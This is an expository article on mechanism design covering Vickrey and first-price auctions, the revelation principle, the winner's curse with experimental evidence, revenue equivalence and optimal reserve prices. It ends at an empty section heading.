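# Mechanism design: rules for auctions, matching, voting and shared projects that make honesty the best strategy

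## What a designer has to decide, and what honest reporting means

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory concerned with writing the rules of institutions such as auctions, elections, school admissions and schemes for sharing the cost of a bridge. Most economists try to predict the results of an existing institution. A mechanism designer starts from the result they want and works back to rules that would bring it about, which is why Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the subject the "engineering" side of economic theory. This is difficult because the best result depends on what people want, which only they know, and they often do better by misstating it.

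*Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) gives the example of a government that wants to award a radio licence to the company that values it most, but does not know what it is worth to any of them. Suppose the true values are $10 million, $8 million and $5 million. If officials ask each company for its value and give the licence to the one that names the highest, every company will exaggerate, because doing so costs it nothing. If the winner must pay its own bid, the companies will understate their values instead. The company with the $10 million value gains nothing by winning with a $10 million bid, so it bids less, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a profit if it does. The others also bid below their values, by amounts that depend on their guesses about rivals. If the first company bids $7 million and the second bids $7.5 million, the second wins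 even though the first values the licence more.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a solution in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In the same paper, *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey also imagined a public agency that buys the whole supply of a commodity and sells it on to users. To find the right price, the agency needs to know how much producers would supply and how much users would buy at each price, but both sides have reason to understate those amounts in the hope of moving the price their way. Vickrey wrote that the agency must "motivate the buyers and sellers to furnish such unbiased reports", which is still a fair description of much of the field's work.

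### Rules, types and goals

A *mechanism* is the set of rules that determines what messages participants may send and what outcome and payments result. The messages are bids in the licence sale and ballots in an election. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, distinguishes the mechanism from the game that people play under it. The mechanism covers only physical facts, such as which combinations of ballots make which candidate president. Adding how each voter feels about the candidates makes it a game. In Hurwicz's example of the 2000 American election, the outcome was George W. Bush, and the payoffs were how people felt about that outcome. The distinction matters because a legislature can change the rules directly but not people's preferences.

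A participant's *type* is their private information, for example what the licence is worth to a company or how a family ranks the local schools. Theorists usually assume that a type concerns only its owner's tastes, but it can also include information that would matter to other participants. In an example from a dissertation chapter titled *Mechanism Design*, a bidder privately knows that the painting on sale is a forgery.

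The designer's goal is a *social choice function*, a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of types. An example is "give the licence to the company that values it most". The rule has to cover every combination because the designer does not know which one is real. A designer who did know would hardly need a mechanism, since the government could pass a law naming the outcome, as Maskin remarks, and the auctioneer could hand over the goods.

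Where money can change hands, most of the theory also assumes *quasi-linear utility*, which means that a participant's payoff is the value of the outcome to them minus what they pay. A company that values the licence at $10 million and pays $8 million has a payoff of $2 million, and would be just as happy with a gift of $2 million. The designer can then measure everyone's values in money and add them up. The assumption requires that nobody's willingness to pay depends on how rich they are, which seems more plausible for a telephone company buying a licence than for a poor household deciding whether to pay towards a bridge.

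### Two standards of honesty

A *dominant strategy* is one that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if honest reporting is a dominant strategy. It is *Bayesian incentive-compatible*, a weaker standard, if honest reporting does at least as well on average as any other report, given a participant's beliefs about the others and assuming that they report honestly. Let u(r, o; t) be the payoff to a participant of type t who reports r when the others report o. Strategy-proofness requires u(t, o; t) ≥ u(r, o; t) for every false report r and every o. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires this inequality only after averaging both sides over the others' true types, using the participant's beliefs about how likely each combination is.

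*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example that shows how much the two standards differ. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. Each reports a value confidentially to a mediator. If the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, the mediator recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two.

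If the buyer is honest, a seller whose true value is $0 and who reports it honestly gets $10 from a $20 buyer and $50 from a $100 buyer, or $30 on average. If the seller claims a value of $80 instead, the $20 buyer doesn't trade but the $100 buyer pays $90, for an average of $45. The seller earns more by lying to an honest buyer, so splitting the difference fails even the weaker standard.

Myerson then revises the plan. A $0 seller and a $100 buyer still always trade at $50. A $0 seller and a $20 buyer now trade at $20, and an $80 seller and a $100 buyer at $80, but the mediator recommends each of these two sales only five times in six. The table gives the expected profit of a seller whose true value is $0.

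| Plan | Seller's report | Buyer's value is $20 | Buyer's value is $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference | $0 (true) | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| Split the difference | $80 (false) | $0 | $90 | $45 |
| Revised plan | $0 (true) | $16.67 | $50 | $33.33 |
| Revised plan | $80 (false) | $0 | $66.67 | $33.33 |

Under the revised plan, lying no longer earns more on average than telling the truth. The two tie, which is enough to make the plan Bayesian incentive-compatible. It is not strategy-proof, because a seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would earn $66.67 by lying and only $50 by telling the truth. The plan works only as long as the mediator keeps the reports confidential and the seller believes the two kinds of buyer are equally likely.

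Strategy-proofness is not fragile in this way. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, say one of its advantages is that the planner needs to know nothing about the participants' psychology beyond basic self-interest. They also warn that there are "far too many economic environments" in which no strategy-proof mechanism gives a satisfactory outcome. Much of mechanism design is therefore about deciding when to accept the weaker standard.

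### The designer's questions, in order

A designer first has to establish who knows what, because this limits every other choice. In a typical auction, each bidder knows their own value and has only beliefs about the others' values. In other settings, the participants know one another's circumstances but the designer does not, so the designer can use one person's report to check another's. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that to build a mechanism in which honesty is best only on average, the designer also has to know what participants believe about each other, and that the right rules ordinarily change when those beliefs do.

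Then the designer has to choose a goal. A government selling licences may want the efficient outcome, which is the one with the largest total value when money can change hands. A private seller is more likely to want revenue. For elections, Maskin mentions choosing the candidate who would beat each rival head to head. For a contract between a home buyer and a builder, he mentions a specification and price that realise every possible gain to both sides. The designer is the government in the licence sale, the seller in the private sale, the long-dead framers of a constitution in the election, and the buyer and builder themselves in the contract.

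The third question is whether money may change hands. Buying votes is illegal, and public school systems generally don't auction places. Without payments, the designer loses the most flexible tool for making honesty worthwhile. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if chance plays no part, only trivial rules can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Payments can overcome this limit when utility is quasi-linear, because the designer then knows how everyone values money, even without knowing their other preferences, and can set charges that cancel the gain from lying. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 did this for public goods, things like clean air that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), their result surprised economists, who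 had generally thought it impossible.

The designer has to decide whether people may refuse to take part. If they may, the rules must satisfy a *participation constraint*, which means that nobody ends up worse off by joining. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard economy where people simply trade what they own, no strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies this constraint always reaches an efficient outcome. It also matters when people can refuse, because those who must commit before they learn their own type may accept rules that they would reject afterwards. Some mechanisms are therefore available only to a body that can compel people to take part, such as a state that can tax.

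*Budget balance*, the requirement that payments collected equal payments made, is the condition designers most often have to give up. Vickrey's marketing agency could get honest reports from both sides, but only by paying producers more than the competitive price and charging users less, with public funds covering the difference. Vickrey doubted that carrying out the scheme in full could ever be justified. A surplus is no easier to handle, because participants who expect a share of it have a new reason to misreport.

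Finally, someone has to administer the rules, and the theory mostly assumes that they do so faithfully. Hurwicz spent much of the 2007 lecture on this assumption. Economists sometimes call an equilibrium self-enforcing because, by definition, nobody gains by switching strategy alone. Hurwicz replied that this covers only legal strategies. People also have illegal ones, such as bribing the official or not paying the bill, and he included these in what he called the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. That requires either physical devices, such as Hurwicz's example of spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, or officials whom somebody can trust or check.

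Real designers seldom get clear answers to all six questions. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) uses the writing of the United States constitution as an example. The delegates had different aims, but much of their disagreement was about what would happen under different sets of rules. Academic papers avoid that disagreement by specifying the rules completely.

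### The revelation principle

Even after the designer has settled the six questions, finding a good mechanism looks hopeless because the rules can take any form. They might require sealed bids, ten rounds of offers, or something with no obvious meaning. Hurwicz recalls that in the simplest version of one scheme for funding public goods, each participant only has to name a number within certain limits.

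The *revelation principle* cuts the search down. Call a mechanism *direct* if each participant's only message is a report of their type. The principle is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and the outcome is the same. (An equilibrium, here, is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone.)

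The proof starts with any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Let sᵢ(tᵢ) be the message that participant i sends in that equilibrium when their type is tᵢ, and let g be the rule that turns messages into an outcome. When the types are t₁, …, tₙ, the outcome is g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

In the direct mechanism, the operator collects reported types r₁, …, rₙ, works out the message each person would have sent if their report were true, and applies the old rule to those messages. The new rule is h(r₁, …, rₙ) = g(s₁(r₁), …, sₙ(rₙ)). If everyone reports honestly, the outcome is the same as under the old rule.

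The remaining step is to show that no one can gain by lying. Suppose everyone else is honest and participant 1, whose type is t₁, reports r₁ instead. The operator then plays s₁(r₁) for them instead of s₁(t₁), while the other messages stay as they were in the original equilibrium. Participant 1 could have sent s₁(r₁) in the original mechanism too, but s₁(t₁) was their equilibrium message, so no other message would have done better for them. The lie therefore gains them nothing, or as Myerson put it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

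The same argument gives a version for dominant strategies, which Gibbard found first. If s₁(t₁) was a dominant strategy in the old mechanism, it does at least as well as s₁(r₁) against any messages, including those the operator computes from the other people's reports, true or false. The direct mechanism is therefore strategy-proof. Myerson later extended the principle to settings where people also take actions that nobody can monitor. In these settings, the operator collects the reports and privately recommends an action to each person, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and follow the recommendation.

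Numbers make the construction less abstract. Two companies bid for a licence, the winner pays its own bid, and each company's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. Vickrey showed that with N bidders of this kind the equilibrium is to bid a fraction (N − 1)/N of one's value, which for two bidders is half. In the equivalent direct mechanism each company reports its value, the operator bids half of the report on its behalf, and the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. Take a company whose value is $80 million, facing an honest rival:

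- If it reports $80 million it wins 80 per cent of the time and pays $40 million, for an expected gain of $32 million.
- If it reports $60 million it wins 60 per cent of the time and pays $30 million, for an expected gain of $30 million.
- If it reports $100 million it always wins and pays $50 million, and the gain is again $30 million.

The company has no reason left to understate, because the operator has already done the understating.

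The revelation principle is most useful to a designer for ruling goals out. If no direct mechanism with honest reporting reaches a goal, then no mechanism of any kind reaches it in equilibrium. The designer's problem therefore reduces to a set of inequalities, as Myerson's trading example shows. A seller is eager to trade if the object is worth $0 to them and reluctant if it is worth $80, while a buyer is eager at $100 and reluctant at $20. Two eager traders always trade at $50. When one trader is eager and the other reluctant, let q be the probability that they trade and y the eager trader's profit if they do.

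An honest $0 seller expects ½qy + ½(50), and one who claims $80 expects ½q(100 − y). Honesty is worthwhile only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y). A $20 buyer will not pay more than $20, so y can be at most 20 and q at most 25/30, or five in six, the fraction used in the revised plan. By the revelation principle, this ceiling holds for every bargaining procedure that treats the two sides alike. Even at the ceiling, a sale that would have helped both parties fails to take place one time in twelve.

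Myerson concludes from this that it makes more sense to compare an institution with the best that any rules could achieve than with an ideal that no institution could reach. The comparison has to allow for the fact that people will tell the truth and take part only when it suits them. Economists call rules that pass this test *incentive-efficient*.

The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that participants can see this. Few people told to report their value and pay half of it would work out on their own that the truth is their best report. Dasgupta and colleagues also warn that the direct mechanism may have other equilibria, in which people lie and the outcome is not what the designer wanted.

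The operator also needs to know a great deal. "Pay half your report" is the right rule for two bidders with that spread of values. If a third such bidder joins and the operator keeps the same rule, a company with a value of $60 million, facing two honest rivals, expects to gain $10.8 million by reporting truthfully and $12.8 million by reporting $80 million. A strategy-proof mechanism avoids this weakness, which is a large part of its appeal. Postlewaite and Schmeidler add that participants may care about things the equilibrium calculation leaves out, such as how badly they could do if someone else makes a mistake, or how much they have to disclose about themselves. A direct mechanism does poorly on disclosure because the operator learns everyone's type. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences accordingly treats direct mechanisms as a tool for calculation: researchers find the best one and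 then translate it back into something more like a real institution.

### From the planning debate to real markets

The field grew out of a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planners could match or beat the market, and Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Hayek added in 1945 that one should compare economic institutions by how well they communicate information scattered among many people. Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated that neither side had defined its terms, and in 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a rule that assigns an outcome to them. Vickrey's auction paper followed in 1961, and at first had little to do with Hurwicz's project. The field grew quickly after 1972, when Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that participants have reason to follow the rules honestly. Gibbard's theorem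 on voting appeared in 1973. In 1977 Maskin asked which goals a designer can reach in every equilibrium, not just in one, in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which a journal published only in 1999 (Maskin 1999). Several economists, including Myerson in 1979, independently extended the revelation principle to people who have only beliefs about one another, and in 1981 Myerson used it to find the auction that raises the most revenue. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2007.

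For most of this time, nobody expected to run a mechanism. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, describes the early ones as metaphors. In 1973 Hurwicz pictured each person at a console, setting dials that determined every trade in the economy. The dials stood for ordinary shopping and haggling. It did not matter whether people could understand the console, because nobody would ever use one. This changed in the 1990s, when economists began to write the rules for auctions of radio spectrum and for the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs. Others have since designed systems that assign pupils to public schools, coordinate electricity generation, swap donated goods between food banks and sell loans from the Bank of England to financial institutions. It now matters whether people understand the rules, since they often use these systems only once in their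 lives and without any practice.

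## Selling one item to the bidder who values it most

The simplest task in mechanism design is to sell one item to whoever values it most. Sellers held auctions long before anyone had a theory of them. Herodotus described auctions in Babylon some 2,500 years ago, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020). Early auction theory compared four formats.

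- In an *ascending* or English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival stopped. Most online auctions of single items work this way.
- In a *descending* or Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells about 20 million flowers a day by this method.
- In a *sealed first-price* auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Governments often award mining leases this way, and public contracts too, with the lowest bid winning.
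- The *sealed second-price* auction is the one Vickrey proposed, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. This format is rarer, though Li notes that dealers were selling stamps to collectors with it by 1893.

Vickrey showed that in theory these four formats reduce to two. In a descending auction, a bidder learns nothing about the others until somebody accepts, which ends the sale. The bidder can therefore only choose a price at which to accept, which is the same decision as choosing a sealed first-price bid and has the same consequences.

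The ascending auction is equivalent to the sealed second-price auction only if bidders know what the item is worth to them. Each bidder then just has to choose a price at which to stop, and whoever has the highest stopping price wins and pays the second-highest. Even so, people in laboratories bid quite differently in the two formats.

### Why honesty is safe under the second-price rule

Suppose Ana values an item at 100, Ben at 80 and Chloe at 50. If all three bid their values under the second-price rule, Ana wins, pays 80 and gains 20. In an ascending auction, Chloe would stop at 50 and Ben at 80, so Ana would again win and pay 80.

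To prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, take any bidder, let v be their value, and let h be the highest bid among their rivals. If they bid more than h, they win, pay h and gain v − h. If they bid less, they gain nothing. Their own bid therefore affects whether they win but never what they pay. There are three cases:

- If h is below v, winning is profitable. A bid of v wins and gains v − h. Any other bid above h gains exactly the same, and any bid below h throws the gain away.
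- If h is above v, winning means a loss. A bid of v loses the auction and gains nothing. Any other bid below h also gains nothing, and any bid above h wins at a price higher than v.
- If h equals v, winning and losing are both worth zero, so the bid makes no difference.

In every case a bid of v does at least as well as any other. The table gives Ben's gain from an honest bid of 80, a low bid of 60 and a high bid of 105.

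| Highest rival bid | Ben bids 60 | Ben bids 80 (his value) | Ben bids 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overbidding loses Ben money only when the highest rival bid lies between his value and his bid, as Ana's bid of 100 does. He then pays 100 for an item worth 80 to him. Underbidding hurts him only when the highest rival bid lies between his bid and his value, because he then misses an item he could have won at a profit. In the other rows a false bid does no harm, so a bidder can keep bidding falsely for some time without any loss.

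The proof doesn't depend on how many rivals Ben has, what they think the item is worth, whether they bid sensibly, or his attitude to risk. Vickrey counted this as a practical advantage, because bidders can concentrate on working out what the item is worth to them instead of researching their rivals. He also considered charging the third-highest bid, but that would give bidders a reason to overbid. If the honest bids were 100, 80 and 50, and Ben's was the 80, the price would be 50, and he could gain 30 by bidding above 100 and winning.

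### Why bidders shade under the first-price rule

Under the first-price rule an honest bid gains nothing, as in the licence sale. If Ben and Chloe bid honestly, Ana does best by bidding just over 80, say 81, for a gain of 19. If Ben bids 60 instead, she does better with 61. Her best bid depends on Ben's, so she has no dominant strategy and has to guess what he will bid. Economists call bidding below one's value *shading*.

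How much to shade depends on what bidders believe. Take n bidders, each of whom knows their own value and thinks every rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the rest. Suppose the rivals all bid some fraction k of their values. A bid of b beats one rival if that rival's value is below b/k, which has probability b/(100k). It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/(100k))ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with value v who bids b expects to gain

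(v − b) × (b/(100k))ⁿ⁻¹.

The 100k doesn't depend on the bid, so the bidder only has to maximise (v − b)bⁿ⁻¹. Its derivative is (n − 1)bⁿ⁻²(v − b) − bⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to zero and dividing by bⁿ⁻² gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which leads to the fraction that Vickrey found:

b = v(n − 1)/n.

This is a maximum because the expected gain is zero at b = 0 and b = v and positive in between, with only one turning point, as the textbook chapter *Auctions* points out. If everybody else bids (n − 1)/n of their value, the best reply is to do the same, so the rule is an equilibrium.

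With three bidders the fraction is two-thirds, so Ana bids 66.67, Ben 53.33 and Chloe 33.33, and Ana wins. With only one rival she would bid 50, and with nine she would bid 90. If all the rivals' values were below v, the highest of them would on average be (n − 1)/n of v. Ana therefore bids what she would expect to pay if she won under the second-price rule, which is why the two rules raise the same revenue on average in this setting.

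To use the formula, Ana must know how many rivals she has and how their values are spread. She must also count on them to hold the same beliefs about her and follow the same rule, and she must care only about her average gain. A small error in any of this can give the item to a bidder who values it less. If Ana wrongly believes she has only one rival, she bids 50 and loses to Ben, who bids 53.33.

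Even when bidders calculate perfectly, the item can go to the one who values it less. Vickrey worked out a case with two bidders, the first with a value anywhere from 0 to 100 and the second with a value that everyone knows to be 80. The second bidder can't settle on a single bid, because the first would learn to bid just above it. In equilibrium, the second bidder picks a bid at random between 40 and 64. If the first bidder's value is 70, they bid about 57 and win whenever the second bidder's bid is lower.

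Laboratory bidders do shade their bids, but less than the theory predicts. Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon (2026), in *Insights from Investigating Endogenous Entry and Self-Selection into Auctions*, trace this finding to experiments James Cox and colleagues published in 1982, and say many others have replicated it. Cox attributed it to risk aversion, since a cautious bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. Other economists disputed this at length.

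### When nobody knows what the item is worth

So far we have assumed that each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others think. Economists call these *private values*. An item has a *common value*, the other extreme, if it is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only an estimate of that worth. The standard example is the right to drill for oil in an unexplored tract, because the oil is worth about the same to any company but each relies on its own geologists' estimate. Most real sales mix the two. For example, someone buying a painting may want both to look at it and to resell it.

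With a common value, honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy even under the second-price rule, because a rival's bid may carry information about what the item is worth. Suppose a tract is equally likely to hold oil worth 100 or nothing, and Ana, who knows only that, is bidding against one rival, Ben.

If Ben has drilled next door and bids 60 when there is oil and 0 when there isn't, Ana should bid more than 60. She then gains 40 when there is oil and pays nothing when there is none. But if Ben knows as little as she does and always bids 60, the same bid makes her pay 60 for a tract worth 50 on average, so she should bid less than 60. No single bid is best in both cases, even though Ana has the same information in each.

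The more familiar danger is the *winner's curse*. Suppose a tract is worth 100, and each of four companies has an estimate equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 130. The estimates are right on average, and a typical set would be 82, 94, 106 and 118. If each company bids its estimate, the company at 118 wins. It loses 18 under the first-price rule and 6 under the second-price rule, where it pays 106. With seven companies, the typical top two estimates are 122.5 and 115, so the second-price loss grows to 15.

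Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give the general formula for this set-up. If estimates can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, the highest of n estimates is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Here ε is 30, so in a first-price auction a company must bid 18 below its estimate against three rivals, or 22.5 below against six, to break even, and lower still to make a profit. In equilibrium, companies bid about 30 below their estimates whether there are four of them or seven, so the company with the 118 estimate bids about 88 and gains 12.

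Krishna (2009) shows in *Auction Theory* that bidders who reason this way do not lose money on average, because in equilibrium they bid less than the item's average value to a winning bidder. Many theorists still use "winner's curse" for the gap between the winner's estimate and the item's likely value, even when bidders fully allow for that gap. Kagel and Levin use the term for the failure to allow for it, which is the sense relevant to the experiments.

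### Evidence for the curse

The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little from leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their view that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against 50 others. The model in *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their reasoning under much more general conditions.

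It is harder to tell whether real bidders fall for it, and the clearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had 419 business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8, but the students didn't know that. They told students how many rivals they had, from 3 to 25, and calculated the average winning bid across all the groups of that size that could be formed from each class.

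The average winning bid was $10.01, for a loss of $2.01, even though the students' low average estimate of $5.13 should have protected them from overpaying. The number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids. A few extremely high bids account for part of the result, and the students had no chance to learn because they got no feedback until the end.

Kagel, Levin and their colleagues designed experiments to deal with both objections. They drew the true value at random and gave each subject a private estimate within a known margin of error. After every auction they showed everyone all the bids, all the estimates and the true value. Subjects started with a cash balance and dropped out if they lost it.

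Over the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost $2.57 on average, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90, and 40 per cent of them went bankrupt. Overbidding was widespread, with 59 per cent of all bids above the break-even level.

Experience helped, but only to a limited extent. Subjects who had already taken part in at least one such experiment earned $4.32 an auction in groups of three or four, against a predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven they lost $0.54, against a predicted gain of $4.82. Bidders in this kind of auction should be more cautious when they have more rivals, but the subjects bid higher. They had learned how much to shade their bids in a small group but didn't understand the reason for doing so. Large groups also lost money in a similar experiment that Thaler reports under the second-price rule, losing $2.15 an auction where the theory predicted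 a gain of $3.95.

Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that subjects who can't lose more than their starting balance have good reason to gamble. Lind and Plott tested this the same year. They ran private-value auctions alongside to give subjects a steady income they could lose, and had them agree to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands. The losses largely persisted. The students weren't unusually naive either, since managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better in a similar experiment. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade.

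In another of Thaler's examples, a buyer bids for a company that is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer than to its present owner. Its value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it. A bid of $60 loses an average of $15 a share when accepted, even though the company is worth $75 to the buyer on average across all possible values. The owner accepts $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so an accepted bid buys a company worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason. When researchers gave 69 business students 20 attempts each, with feedback, only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

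The American property company Zillow, which lost $881 million in 2021 buying houses to resell, probably had a similar problem. Wolitzky's *Lecture 21* (2022) explains that Zillow could predict house prices better than the average owner. But the owners who accepted its offers tended to know of something wrong with their house.

The evidence from oil leases is more ambiguous. One study of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases sold between 1954 and 1969 found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, in present value at a discount rate of 12.5 per cent. Another study, which used a discount rate of 5 per cent after inflation and different assumptions about oil prices, found that the companies made money overall, although 12 of the 18 largest bidders would have made more by bidding less. Kagel and Levin add that companies may have allowed properly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more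 than usual.

### Choosing a format

The case for an ascending or second-price auction is strong when values are private and bidders either differ a lot or seldom bid. The item goes to the bidder who values it most, and no one has to study their rivals. In the sealed version, bidders also don't have to be present at the same time, but the winner has to trust that the runner-up's bid is real.

If the designer used a first-price auction, bidders would spend money to find out about one another, and the winner would sometimes resell the item at a profit to a losing bidder. The bids would also be a poor guide to bidders' values, because the designer couldn't tell whether a low bid came from someone who valued the item little or someone who bid far below their value.

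First-price and descending auctions suit bidders who are much alike and bid often. Descending auctions are quick, which matters for cut flowers. Both formats also give steadier results than ascending auctions. For three bidders with evenly spread values, Vickrey's formulas imply that an ascending auction has three times the variance in price and nine times the variance in the winner's gain. Winners can also check the price themselves, because they pay their own bids.

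If the item has a pure common value, any of the four formats is efficient, because the item is worth the same to everybody. The remaining concern is whether winners lose money, and the ascending auction has an advantage because bidders can watch one another drop out. In the example with estimates of 82, 94, 106 and 118, the lowest company stops at 82, which reveals its estimate. Each remaining company can then set its limit at the midpoint between 82 and its own estimate. The company that estimated 106 stops at 94, and the company that estimated 118 wins a tract worth 100 for 94. Bidders in a sealed second-price auction can't see one another drop out, so it is no longer equivalent to the ascending auction.

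In laboratory experiments, inexperienced bidders still lost money in ascending auctions, but less than in sealed first-price ones. More experienced bidders averaged their own estimate with the latest price at which someone had dropped out, instead of using the midpoint rule, and ended up with almost the same prices as that rule would have produced.

A designer who uses a sealed auction in such a case should look for winners who default or regret their purchase, and for large gaps between the top two bids. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In 26 per cent of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Thaler thinks this is consistent with a winner's curse, although it doesn't prove that anyone bid irrationally. Bids that rise when more rivals join are another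 warning sign, but only if the value is common, because theory predicts such bids under a first-price rule with private values.

The losses may also be less visible in a real market than in a laboratory, because real bidders can leave. Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon describe an experiment in which Cox and colleagues offered subjects a safe alternative to bidding for a common-value item. Those who couldn't bid profitably took it, and the winner's curse became much weaker. A designer who chose badly might therefore see few losses but a shrinking number of bidders.

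## Setting a reserve price and attracting bidders to raise revenue

Many sellers care more about revenue than about who gets the item. In the standard model, their choice of auction format doesn't affect average revenue. Vickrey found that his four formats raise the same average revenue in some simple cases, and Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved a much more general result, the *revenue equivalence theorem*.

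The theorem assumes that each bidder knows their own value, that knowing one bidder's value reveals nothing about another's, and that everyone cares only about their average gain. The seller's average revenue then depends only on who gets the item in each possible situation and how much a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain. Two auctions that are the same in both respects raise the same amount on average, even if their payment rules differ.

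To see why, let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder with value v wins in equilibrium, and U(v) their average gain. This bidder could always behave like someone with a lower value w. They would win with probability Q(w) and pay what that person pays, but the item would be worth v − w more to them, so they would gain U(w) + (v − w)Q(w). In equilibrium this can't exceed U(v). Running the argument in the other direction gives an upper limit as well:

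(v − w)Q(w) ≤ U(v) − U(w) ≤ (v − w)Q(v).

As w approaches v, the two bounds meet, so U rises at the rate Q(v). A bidder's average gain U(v) is the lowest type's gain plus the area under Q up to v. The bidder's average payment is vQ(v) − U(v), so once Q and the lowest type's gain are fixed, neither the average gain nor the average payment depends on the payment rule.

If two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the higher value always wins, a bidder with value v wins with probability Q(v) = v/100, and both the average gain and the average payment are v²/200. A bidder with a value of 80 therefore wins 80 per cent of the time and pays 32 on average. Under the first-price rule, they bid 40 and pay that when they win. Under the second-price rule, they pay the losing bid, which averages 40 when they win. If both bidders had to pay their bids, win or lose, this bidder would bid 32.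 Averaged over all values, each bidder pays 16.7, so the seller earns 33.3 on average under all three rules.

### The best reserve price

To earn more, the seller has to change who gets the item. One way is to set a *reserve price*, below which the seller won't sell. In a second-price auction, the reserve works like an extra rival bid, so bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy. The table shows what a reserve of 50 does in the example.

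| The two bidders' values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 50 | 1/4 | 16.7 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 25 | 50 |
| Both above 50 | 1/4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| All cases | 1 | 33.3 | 41.7 |

The reserve raises the seller's revenue by 8.3 on average, but it leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time, even though the seller has no use for it and both bidders want it. The bidders together lose 16.7 on average, half of what they would have gained without a reserve.

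Myerson proved that no other rules, however elaborate, could earn more than 41.7 here. The proof starts from the average payment, vQ(v) − U(v). Giving a bidder with value v a better chance of winning has a hidden cost, because everyone with a higher value could pretend to have value v and so must receive a larger gain to stay honest. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) the density at v. The share of bidders with higher values is 1 − F(v). Allowing for their extra gain, a bidder's average payment equals the average of Q(v) multiplied by

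c(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Economists now call c(v) the *virtual value*. In the example, F(v) is v/100 and f(v) is 1/100, so the virtual value is v − (100 − v), or 2v − 100. The seller does best by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that virtual value is at least what the item is worth to the seller. If the item is worth nothing to the seller, the reserve is the value at which 2v − 100 = 0, which is 50. By revenue equivalence, a first-price auction with the same reserve also earns 41.7.

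This works directly only if a bidder's virtual value rises with their value, which Myerson calls the regular case. Otherwise the best auction treats all values within certain ranges as equal.

Riley and Samuelson (1981) found that the best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders, though it adds less revenue as more bidders take part. With three bidders, the reserve of 50 raises average revenue only from 50 to 53.1, and the chance that the item goes unsold drops to one in eight.

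If bidders differ, the auction that raises the most revenue on average may not sell to the one with the highest value. Suppose Ana's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and Ben's anything from 0 to 150. Their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 150. If Ana's value is 70 and Ben's is 90, her virtual value is 40 and his is 30, so Ana wins and pays 65, the lowest value with which she would still have won. The handicap makes Ben more likely to lose if he understates a high value.

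### What another bidder is worth

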